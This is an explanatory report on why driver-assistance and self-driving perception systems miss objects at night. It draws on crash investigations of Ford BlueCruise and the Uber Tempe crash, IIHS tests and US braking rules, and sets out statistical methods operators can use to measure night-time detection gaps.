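| Lane change involving a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Side road to high-speed main road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

In the second case, fewer than 2,000 extra examples, about 0.1% of the dataset, reduced the error by about a quarter. (The paper gives 22.8%, but its error figures imply 24.6%.) On these figures, doubling the examples of one rare situation reduces its error by about 13% to 17%, while doubling the entire dataset reduces the average error by about 12%. The comparison is rough, because one figure concerns two difficult situations and the other all driving, but doubling the examples of one rare situation takes far less data.

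*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also concludes from this work that adding rare situations is more effective than adding randomly chosen driving data. The experiment concerns planning, and neither situation is specific to night, but the result is consistent with Xu's finding that the first 5,000 night images produced most of the improvement in detection.

### Will enough driving cover everything?

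The case for scale is stronger than the first example suggests, because its million frames, at 10 frames a second, cover only 28 hours of driving. Those hours contain two encounters with the unlit sign. With the same mix of conditions, Waymo's 447,000 hours would contain about 32,000. A company with that much driving data has probably recorded many rare conditions already, and its difficulty is finding and labelling them.

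Models may also handle some conditions absent from their training data. Zheng and colleagues removed two types of situation from the training data and tested the planner on them. When trained on 50,000 examples of other driving, the planner did much worse on the missing types than on similar familiar ones. With 2 million examples, the gap was much smaller, and the planner did better on one missing type, steering around an obstacle at high speed, than on familiar situations. The training data included fast driving and slow obstacle avoidance separately, and the planner apparently learned to combine them.

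The opposing view is that there are too many kinds of rare event for any fleet to encounter them all. Suppose 1,000 kinds each occur once in 100,000 hours, and a million other kinds each occur once in 100 million hours. Each group then produces an average of one event every 100 hours. After a million hours, a fleet has encountered nearly all of the first group but only about 1% of the second. Roughly half of the rare events it encounters next will still be of a new kind. Ten times as much driving reduces that share only to about 45%. Nobody knows whether real roads have this many very rare kinds of event, though developers can estimate how much they have yet to see.

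Waymo's experience offers some support for this view. Its 2025 dataset included construction zones, road closures and freeways, yet its cars missed the ramp closures in 2026. This isn't conclusive, because poor recognition may not have been the only cause, and Waymo may not have trained the cars on that dataset.

Much of night perception depends on whether a model can combine what it already knows. Zheng's planner could combine familiar manoeuvres, but the Indian sign detectors trained only on daytime images found almost nothing at night. More daytime driving data, in any quantity, is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of unlit signs. A few thousand varied night examples could help far more, if annotators can locate the signs in them.

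## What have road crashes and track tests shown?

Crash investigators have to work from whatever the car recorded, whereas researchers can retrain a detector on night images and measure what changes. The car's records may show whether a sensor registered an obstacle and what the software did next, but they rarely show why. To prove that missing training data caused a crash, investigators would need to find out what data the model was trained on or show that a retrained version would have braked, and those who investigated the best-documented night crashes did neither.

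### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E electric cars drove into stationary vehicles on American motorways at night, eight days apart, and three people died. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 driver-assistance system, in its hands-free mode. The fullest account is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

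| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 p.m., 24 February | 3:16 a.m., 3 March |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Lighting | Street lamps covering all lanes | Between two lamps, little direct light |
| Stationary vehicles | Honda CR-V | Hyundai Elantra, with a Toyota Prius in front |
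| Deaths | Honda driver | Elantra and Prius drivers |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None | None |

Each Mach-E had a forward-facing camera and five radars. A second camera, on the steering column, tracks the driver's gaze.

In San Antonio, the driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for about a second at most, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

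The driver of a car ahead of the Ford, who had just swerved around the Honda, told investigators that she did not recall seeing any lights on it. But police video from after the crash shows the Honda's tail lights on and a hazard light flashing. In the laboratory, investigators also found that a filament in the left rear lamp had stretched, which happens when a hot filament is suddenly jolted. This suggests that the brake light or the parking light was on at impact, although they could not tell which.

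The Honda probably had at least one rear light on, and it stood under street lamps on a straight road with a line of sight of about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Ford's manual warns that the car may have trouble detecting vehicles without tail lights at night. If the Honda had had no lights on, the crash would have been a natural example of a detector that relies on lamps.

The module that should have stored the Ford's sensor detections recorded nothing, possibly because the crash cut its power, so what the sensors detected is unknown. Data from other modules show only that automatic emergency braking was switched on and that the system never issued a command to brake. The camera may have missed the Honda, or the system may have detected it with too little confidence to act.

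### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The same module did record the Philadelphia crash. It stored what the combined camera and radar system reported about the vehicle ahead in the Ford's lane:

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving vehicle, 71 metres ahead and about 5 metres to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | Stationary vehicle, 15 metres ahead |
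| 0.2 | Stationary vehicle, 8 metres ahead |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars, and the stationary one was the Elantra. The system rated its confidence in its detections 0 out of 5, and emergency braking required a 5. It requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, and the driver may never have received it. The car would have hit the Elantra at about 61 mph even if it had braked at 1 g as soon as the system registered the Elantra.

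The camera reported no threat at any point, although the module found no blockage or fault. The NTSB concludes that the late detection most likely came from radar. Radar often fails to distinguish stopped cars from roadside structures, so a radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking.

The module also saved one forward image per second, at only 160 by 120 pixels. The image from two seconds before impact shows distant lights or reflectors. In the image from one second before impact, investigators could make out the Elantra about 30 metres away and what looked like a person beside it. At least some information about the car had therefore reached the camera, which still reported no threat.

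That image is evidence of a perception failure at 30 metres, but a car at this speed needs about 100 metres to stop, on the braking assumptions used earlier. The image doesn't show whether perception also failed at that distance, where the Genesis may have blocked the Ford's view. Investigators couldn't establish when the Genesis changed lanes because the module kept only two seconds of data.

### Why neither car braked

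BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, would not have slowed either car even if the camera had detected the stationary vehicles. Ford had designed this function to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, so that it would not brake suddenly for a sign or a bridge, and both cars were travelling faster than that.

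This was a rule engineers chose, and training on more night images would not change it, although a more reliable detector might let the engineers relax it.

Emergency braking was a separate function with no such speed limit for vehicles. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems combining radar and camera to reach the confidence level needed to brake in these conditions, citing high speed, a stationary vehicle, nearby vehicles changing course and darkness. The trade-off between misses and false alarms applies here too, and the threshold is very high because the braking is so forceful.

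The standard tests of the time would not have revealed the problem. The US government's emergency-braking test with a stopped vehicle ahead went up to 25 mph, and Europe's went up to 80 km/h (50 mph). The Mach-E did well in both. The NTSB found that a stationary vehicle, highway speed and night together were likely more than the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle.

Even so, the official probable causes centre on the drivers. In San Antonio, the Board blamed the driver, who failed to respond because he was distracted and relied too heavily on the automation. It listed two contributing factors: the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position, which may have resulted from its driver being drunk. In Philadelphia, it blamed the driver's impairment by alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and her or his distraction, probably by a phone. The contributing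 factors were the car's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function with BlueCruise.

These conclusions are compatible, because a Level 2 driver is responsible for whatever the system misses. But the software meant to keep the drivers watching the road also failed, rating both as attentive in the last five seconds before each crash. In San Antonio, a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset its distraction timer. In Philadelphia, the driver appeared to be holding a phone in line with her view of the road.

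The Board does not list a gap in training data among its findings. Such a gap is possible, because the camera's software failed to report a car that people could recognise in the Philadelphia image. But the software might also have missed the car in daylight at the same speed and angle, and nobody has published a matched daytime test.

### The federal defect investigation

NHTSA opened its own investigation into BlueCruise on 25 April 2024. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 17 January 2025, covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-E cars from model years 2021 to 2024, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). At this stage the agency tests vehicles and requests more technical information before deciding whether to seek a recall. The case is separate from its investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

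The agency identified four other collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or stationary objects. Two involved BlueCruise cars, and two involved Ford models with a similar hands-on system. The agency also had 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash, from a much larger group of Ford and Lincoln vehicles. Many drivers said they had to brake hard because cruise control had not slowed for a vehicle ahead.

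NHTSA concluded that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and in night-time lighting "appear to be factors". It gives 62 mph as the speed at which cruise control stops responding to stationary objects. The agency also notes that poor illumination may limit the system's performance, but it does not try to separate the effect of lighting from that of training data.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

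The best-known night crash of a self-driving car had a different cause. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. It had radar and lidar as well as cameras.

The Board's 2019 report on the crash gives the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classified as | Predicted movement |
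|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

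Radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. The car was travelling at about 44 mph and, on the same braking assumptions as before, needed roughly 42 metres to stop. That left more than three seconds to recognise the danger and start braking.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, so her steady movement across the road had too little effect on the prediction. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

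The system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent unnecessary emergency braking. By then the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian, and it only sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit her at about 39 mph.

The sensors worked, but classification, prediction and planning failed. Darkness is an unlikely explanation for those failures, because radar and lidar don't need light from the scene. It might have mattered far more if the car had relied on cameras alone.

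Uber's training data may have included few examples of people walking bicycles across dark roads, which could explain why the labels kept changing, but this is only an inference. The rules that discarded the pedestrian's path and delayed braking were design decisions, and better classification alone would not have removed the delay.

The Board again named the human supervisor as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and oversight of its operators.

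### Braking for pedestrians on a dark test track

Track tests avoid some of the uncertainty of crash investigations because testers control the light, the speed and the pedestrian. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, added a night test to its pedestrian programme in 2022. The next year it made the test a requirement for its highest safety award, according to an IIHS release reproduced in Automotive World's *IIHS*.

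In the night test, an adult dummy either crosses the road or stands near the edge of the car's lane, partly in the car's path and facing away from it. The car approaches at 12 and 25 mph in the crossing test and at 25 and 37 mph in the standing test. Testers run each test with low beams and again with high beams, without street lighting. In the first published results, from August 2022, four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating, seven earned the next one, eight earned the lowest passing grade and four earned no credit.

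A good night rating applies only to the speeds and obstacles in the test. The Mustang Mach-E, one of the four cars with the top rating, could detect and brake for a pedestrian in the dark at up to 37 mph, but two Mach-Es later failed to brake for vehicles at over 70 mph. Ford limits its pedestrian braking to 50 mph, so at that speed it would not have operated for the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra in Philadelphia.

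In 2025, IIHS reported an experiment with three 2023 models, the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 25 mph in the dark towards a dummy crossing the road. Researchers varied the road lighting and the dummy's outfit. The outfits included plain black clothing, a reflective jacket, and reflective strips on the limbs, which help human drivers recognise a walking person.

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it only once. Reflective clothing generally made the Honda and Mazda less likely to slow down, even though it reflects more headlamp light back to the car than black clothing does.

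Low light alone can't explain that result. The strips may have been so bright that they overexposed parts of the image and hid the outline of the body. The models may have been trained on few images of people in reflective clothing, and so treated the separate bright bands as something other than a person. Engineers may also have made the software ignore reflective objects that cause false alarms, such as posts and cones.

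The Subaru shows that a production car could brake for the dummy in these conditions. But its cameras, headlamps and software are all different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Missing training data is a reasonable inference, and a manufacturer could test it by retraining the same system on images of people in reflective clothing and repeating the runs.

### What the US standard requires at night

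The US finalised a braking standard in May 2024 that goes well beyond these tests. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 will require emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians on all new cars and light trucks. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its main requirements:

- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h).
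- It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph.

NTSB says the requirements for braking for other vehicles also apply at night, with low beams, whereas Harris and colleagues mention darkness only for pedestrians. This difference matters for crashes like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia, because a system that passes a daytime test may still miss a stopped car after dark. In November 2024, NHTSA amended the rule in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024). The amendment clarified the rules for warning signals and corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian, but left most of the standard unchanged.

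The standard would not have required either BlueCruise car to stop in time, because both were travelling faster than 62 mph. It would have required only that they brake before impact, with no minimum amount of braking. That braking could still greatly reduce the risk of serious injury. The Board calculated that a car braking at 1 g needs 146 feet (45 metres) to stop from 62 mph. A car travelling at 74 mph that began braking at the same distance from an obstacle would hit it at about 39 mph. In one study of rear-end collisions, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

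The compliance date is still 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small ones. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The extension is only a proposal, although Land Line's *NHTSA* describes it as settled.

The agency's reasons include the newest evidence on night braking. CollisionWeek reports that the systems struggled at high speed and in low light in preliminary government tests of 2025 models. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In the notice, NHTSA said it was unsure whether manufacturers could comply by 2029, and that they might be unable to sell some vehicles.

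Carmakers had already sued to block the rule in January 2025. Their trade group argues that avoiding a collision at 62 mph is unrealistic and that cars built to the standard would brake unpredictably, according to a Reuters report on Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

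Poor test results in low light can support either side, since manufacturers may need more time but drivers also have more to gain from a strict requirement. Because the agency tests complete cars, the results don't show whether carmakers need better sensors and headlamps or more night training data.

### Crash rates by lighting

Emergency braking for pedestrians shows the same weakness in the dark. A 2022 IIHS study compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without the system. Cars with it had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall. The reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads in darkness or twilight, but the system made virtually no difference on unlit roads at night. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen on unlit roads after dark, according to the release in Automotive World.

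More people are on the streets by day than at night, so raw counts of day and night crashes are a poor measure of how well a system works. Comparing cars with and without the system in the same lighting removes much of this difference in exposure.

Some of the apparent effect of darkness may come from speed, because unlit roads are often fast roads, where cars may be travelling too fast for the system to stop them. The study also found no benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph or higher. Street lamps make pedestrians visible beyond the reach of low beams, and they also produce images more like those in the city datasets described earlier. The results therefore fit both a training-data cause and the limits of headlamps. The study predates the IIHS night test, so newer cars may do better.

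There is less evidence on how Level 2 systems perform at night. A 2024 IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars, cited by the NTSB, found that cars with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The study took account of headlamp ratings and visibility conditions, but it was designed to measure the systems' overall effect and doesn't show whether they do worse after dark.

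Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The reports include the lighting but not how many miles the cars drove in each condition, so researchers need a separate record of night mileage to calculate a night crash rate.

The reports are also incomplete. Ford filed 35 between July 2021 and December 2025, and at least 16 came from drivers or their representatives. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from federal investigators. If Ford can take weeks to hear about a fatal crash, it probably never hears about many minor ones. The database may therefore overrepresent severe crashes, including fast ones at night.

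Driverless fleets have better crash records than human drivers do, because their operators can log every mile and retrieve data from every collision. They also report minor contacts that human drivers might never mention to the police. Comparing the two groups by lighting is still difficult. In *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) found that automated cars had lower odds of an accident than human drivers in most situations, but about five times higher odds at dawn or dusk.

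That figure does not mean that automated cars have five times as many accidents per mile at dusk. The study compared accidents with other accidents, so the result also depends on when each group drives. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Driverless fleet | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles at night | 50% | 20% |
| Share of crashes at night | 30% | 25% |
| Night crash rate relative to own day rate | 0.43 | 1.33 |

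The fleet has a larger share of its crashes at night, yet its crash rate falls after dark while the human rate rises.

A lack of twilight images in training also doesn't easily explain the dusk result, because the detector PETR lost almost no accuracy at dusk on the DrivIng route. Low sun, heavier traffic at those hours or differences in when the cars were on the road could all contribute. To test a training-data explanation, an operator would have to check, for each of its dusk collisions, whether the perception model detected the other road user in time.

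## How do operators measure a night-time gap?

Collisions are too rare to show what a perception model misses, so operators can use recordings of uneventful driving, in which a fleet passes thousands of signs, pedestrians and parked cars every night. The operator divides the recordings into slices, takes a sample from each, and establishes what was really there. It then compares recall (the share of those objects the model found) by day and at night.

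### Dividing up the night

A useful slice of the data specifies lighting, road type, object and distance, such as permanent signs on unlit rural roads, 60 to 90 metres ahead. "Night" alone is too broad. If 95% of the signs that a fleet passes at night are on lit streets, the model could miss half of the signs on unlit roads and its overall night recall would fall by only 2.5 percentage points.

An operator can judge how dark a scene was by calculating the sun's height from the time and place, and can use a map of street lamps to find unlit roads. The camera's exposure setting is also useful, because cameras use longer exposures in dark scenes. The time of day alone is a poor measure of darkness, because 8 p.m. is dark in December but may be daylight in June.

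Combining four kinds of light, five kinds of road, ten kinds of object and four distance bands gives 800 slices, and 300 examples of each would come to 240,000. Operators therefore have to merge some slices. They should settle the list before they see any scores, because even if a model did equally well everywhere, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 40 of the 800 slices as unusually bad.

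Operators must select the test examples without using the model being tested. If an operator uses that model to find frames with a sign in view, the signs it missed are left out, and its recall will look close to perfect.

Xu describes a cheaper check that needs no labels. It reduces each image to a few numbers that capture the main differences between images, then uses a statistical test to measure how far a set of night images is from the training images. An operator could run this on every slice to decide where to look first. However, a large distance shows only that the night images differ from the training images, and the model may still handle them well.

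### Sampling encounters instead of frames

Few randomly chosen recordings would contain an unlit sign, so the operator samples each slice separately and later weights the results by how common each slice is on the road. Within each slice, the operator should choose recordings at random. Clips that a car saved because its driver braked hard are useful for training but a poor basis for estimating recall.

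Suppose an operator samples 60 encounters, each with a different unlit sign, and the model detects 57 of the signs, giving a recall of 95%. (The figures in this and later worked examples are invented.) Each encounter may last 50 frames, but the operator has 60 independent results, not 3,000, because a model that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

The test signs should also be new to the model. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public datasets whose training and test sets contain the same places. When researchers divided the data so that no place appeared in both sets, models that draw road maps from sensor data scored significantly lower.

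A robotaxi operator needs to measure recall both on signs in the training data and on signs from streets outside it. Because the fleet drives the same streets every night, the first is a fair measure of how well the model handles its current routes. The second is a better guide to how it will handle new signs and new cities.

Abbaspour and colleagues also mention software that finds near-duplicate images by comparing compact codes calculated from them. It would probably work less well at night, because a day image and a night image of the same sign may have very different codes, and images of dark roads in two different towns may have similar ones.

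### Establishing what was really there

The operator needs ground truth that doesn't depend on the camera image under test. Each of the usual sources leaves something out:

| Source | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | The position of a sign or person in darkness | The text on a sign, and anything out of range |
| Later frames | The type and text of a sign, once the car is closer | Signs that never become readable |
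| Daytime revisit | Permanent signs that are dark at night | Pedestrians and temporary signs |
| Human review | Unusual objects, and errors in the other sources | Anything the reviewer can't make out |

Later frames are the cheapest source of labels, because software can do most of the labeling. Once the car is close enough to read a sign, the software calculates where the sign must have been in earlier frames and labels it there. But this produces labels only for signs that the car eventually reads. Suppose a car passes 100 signs, never reads 10 of them, and reads 81 of the other 90 early enough. Recall calculated from the labels would be 90% (81 of 90), but the true recall is 81% (81 of 100).

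The count of 60 signs in the main example has a similar problem if reviewers found them by looking at the night images, because they would have missed any signs they couldn't see. If a daytime revisit reveals four more signs on the same roads, the model found 57 of 64, and its recall is 89% rather than 95%.

The 89% describes the risk to the car, which needs to obey a sign whether or not its camera can read it. The difference between the two figures can help identify the cause. People could see the first three missed signs in the images, so more training data might help the model find them. The other four probably reflected too little light, and may need better headlamps, cleaner signs or an entry in the map.

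### Recall at the distance that matters

A sign that the model finds just before the car passes it counts as found, even if the car has no time to respond. The operator should therefore record how far away each sign was when the model first detected it. For the original 60 signs, the results might be:

| Distance to the sign | Signs found by then | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 21 | 35% | 24% to 48% |
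| 90 m | 42 | 70% | 57% to 80% |
| 60 m | 54 | 90% | 80% to 95% |
| 30 m | 57 | 95% | 86% to 98% |

Under the earlier braking assumptions, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 90 metres to stop. If the sign means that the road ahead is closed, the relevant recall is 70%, the share of signs the model detects in time to stop, even though it eventually detects 95%.

The operator should use the same detection threshold by day and at night, and report false alarms for each slice of the data. Otherwise it could close the measured gap by lowering the threshold at night, without improving the detector.

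### How certain is 57 out of 60?

With only 60 signs, chance has a large effect on the result. The simplest 95% interval for a recall of 95% runs from 89.5% to 100.5%, which is impossible at the top end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a recall p measured on n signs, it is:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.95 and n = 60, it runs from about 86% to 98%. The true miss rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 14%.

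If the operator had wrongly treated the 3,000 frames as independent, the interval would have been 94% to 96%. Repeated visits cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If the 60 encounters had involved only 20 signs, each passed three times, and the model had missed the same sign all three times, the result would be 19 out of 20, with an interval of 76% to 99%.

The day-night gap is even less certain than the night recall because it also depends on the daytime measurement. Suppose the model finds 588 of 600 comparable signs by day, or 98%. The measured gap is 3 points, but its 95% interval runs from just below zero to almost 12 points, so there could be no gap or a large one. With 600 signs at night and the same recall, the interval would narrow to between 1 and 5 points.

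### When the model misses nothing

Suppose the operator improves the model, and the new version finds all of the next 300 unlit signs. Its miss rate isn't necessarily zero. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 encounters, the upper bound is about 1%. The number of encounters needed rises in proportion as the target becomes stricter, and a single miss adds more than half again:

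| To show a miss rate below | Encounters with no misses | Encounters with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

In the earlier example of a rare unlit sign, 28 hours of driving contained two encounters. At that rate, 3,000 encounters would take about 42,000 hours. That is too much driving for a small test fleet, but a fleet of 3,871 vehicles, the number Waymo recalled, would finish in just over a day if each car drove ten hours a day. Finding enough different signs and establishing the ground truth for each one is harder.

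The operator can run later versions of the model on the same recordings, so it needs to do less driving. But if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes, they are in effect training it on the test, and the bound no longer holds.

### Weighting by exposure and severity

Once each slice has a miss rate, the operator has to decide which ones matter most. It can multiply how often an encounter happens by the probability of a miss and by a weight for the likely harm. Here is what the result might look like for 10,000 sign encounters at night:

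| Slice | Encounters | Miss rate | Severity weight | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, lit street | 9,000 | 0.5% | 1 | 45 |
| Speed limit, unlit road | 900 | 3% | 1 | 27 |
| Stop sign, unlit road | 90 | 5% | 20 | 90 |
| Ramp closed, unlit | 10 | 20% | 50 | 100 |

Overall recall is 99.2%. Yet the last two slices, which make up 1% of the encounters, account for almost three-quarters of the weighted misses.

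The severity weights are a judgement, and the most important row is also the least certain. If the 20% comes from two misses in ten test encounters, the Wilson interval for the miss rate is 6% to 51%, and the 100 weighted misses could be between about 28 and 255. The operator would learn more from testing another hundred ramp closures than another ten thousand speed limits on lit streets.

### Estimating what the fleet has never met

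None of these calculations covers a type of condition that is missing from the recordings altogether. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed a way to estimate how common such types are when they worked together at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published it in 1953, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). The probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is roughly:

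(number of types met exactly once) / (total number of encounters)

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 night encounters, and 40 types of condition have each occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a type the fleet has not recorded is 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%, which is one encounter in 250.

This works because an encounter removed at random from the recordings stands in for the next one on the road. Its type is missing from the remaining recordings only if that type occurred exactly once, which is true of 40 encounters in 10,000.

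The method can detect a long tail of rare events, such as the million very rare kinds in the earlier example, even if the operator doesn't know in advance how many kinds exist. After a million hours, the fleet would have recorded about 20,000 events, of which about 9,900 were the only one of their kind. This gives an estimate that about half of the next events will be of a new kind, which is correct.

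Good–Turing estimation assumes that encounters are independent, and video frames violate this assumption badly. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) analyses a sequence in which every item appears at least twice in a row, as a sign does in successive frames. Almost nothing occurs exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero however many new items are still to come. If each item repeats for 2 to 10 steps and there are far more kinds of item than steps, the probability that the next step brings something new is about one in six, but the estimate after 1,000 steps would be at most 0.2%. Operators should therefore count each encounter once, and treat a single night's roadworks as one event even if many cars drive past.

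The estimate is also valid only if future driving resembles past driving. If a fleet moves from Phoenix to a snowy city, its operator has to make a new estimate from driving there.

The estimate depends heavily on how finely the operator divides conditions into types. It is zero if "night" is a single type and 100% if every encounter is its own type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. They extend the estimate to types with too few examples by calculating the share of situations whose type has appeared fewer than, say, five times. Dividing 14 activities into 78 types by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement increased that share, and a still finer division raised it to about 95%.

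Pal and colleagues found about the same share in a set of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and present this as evidence that the method works across fields. But a small sample divided into many types will always produce a high figure. The researchers also calculated these results directly from the shares in each sample, which leaves out any type that never appeared. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for night driving, but an operator could use one to track its own progress if it kept the same list of types.

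A type's rarity also doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type by its risk, but an operator can't weight a condition that nobody has thought of.

### Signals from the fleet

Checking recordings by hand is slow, so operators also use signals that cars generate as they drive. When a supervising driver takes over, the system may have missed something. A driverless car may send a request for help to a remote worker, and a car with or without a driver may brake hard for an object it detected late. Operators can also run a new model in "shadow mode", in which it processes the sensor data but doesn't control the car. The car then saves moments when the new model's output differs from the current model's or from what the driver did.

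These signals work well for finding training examples, but they can't measure recall, because a miss that nobody notices leaves no record. A car that fails to detect a ramp-closure sign won't brake for it or request help. In shadow mode, two models trained on similar data are likely to miss the same sign and so produce matching outputs.

Takeovers can even point the wrong way at night, when the driver sees less too:

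| | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Signs passed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Signs the system missed | 100 | 200 |
| Share of misses the driver noticed | 60% | 20% |
| Takeovers | 60 | 40 |

The system misses twice as many signs at night, but the number of takeovers falls by a third.

To find misses that went unnoticed, operators can check a random sample of recordings, including those in which nothing seemed to happen. They can also compare two sources to estimate how many misses neither has caught. Suppose a lidar check finds 80 misses on a set of drives, driver takeovers reveal 30, and 12 appear in both. The lidar check then caught 12 of the 30 misses that drivers noticed, or 40%. If the sources are independent, it also caught about 40% of all misses, so the total is about 200. The two sources together found 98, which leaves about 102 that neither caught. The real number is probably higher,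 because a miss involving a nearby, obvious sign is more likely to show up in both sources.

### What Waymo and Tesla have published

Waymo has published more about its methods than most operators. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether new software is ready. One compares predicted collision rates at each level of severity with those of human drivers. The predictions combine real collisions with simulations of how near misses might have ended. For scenarios with a high potential for injury, another criterion covers how many of the foreseeable ones Waymo has tested and how often it discovers new ones. The discovery rate serves the same purpose as the Good–Turing estimate.

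None of the twelve criteria is specific to darkness or to the perception model's recall, and the paper doesn't give Waymo's targets. The criteria do allow Waymo to approve a release partially, by excluding a condition such as dense fog, limiting the number of miles, or introducing the software gradually. An operator that found a large gap on unlit roads could restrict its cars in the same way.

Waymo's most detailed public figures on night driving concern crashes. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared 127 million driverless miles with human driving in the same four areas. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that 1.5% of human mileage falls in the overnight hours, compared with four times that share,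 or about 6%, for Waymo's cars.

Comparing simple averages would therefore be unfair to Waymo. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that human drivers would have crashed 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the ordinary human average if they had driven at the same times and places as the fleet. Compared with this adjusted rate, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury (interval 77% to 88%). Waymo's rate was lower in every period they examined, but for serious and fatal injuries the difference was statistically significant in only some periods, including midnight to 4 a.m.

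These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers late at night. They don't show whether the cars perform worse at night than by day. Suppose the human crash rate rises from 1 to 4 after dark, and the fleet's rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The fleet's advantage grows from 80% to 90% even though its own crash rate doubles. Tiredness and alcohol make human drivers worse at night, so a fleet can have a large advantage over them even with a large perception gap. The study also groups crashes by hour of day, not by whether the road was lit.

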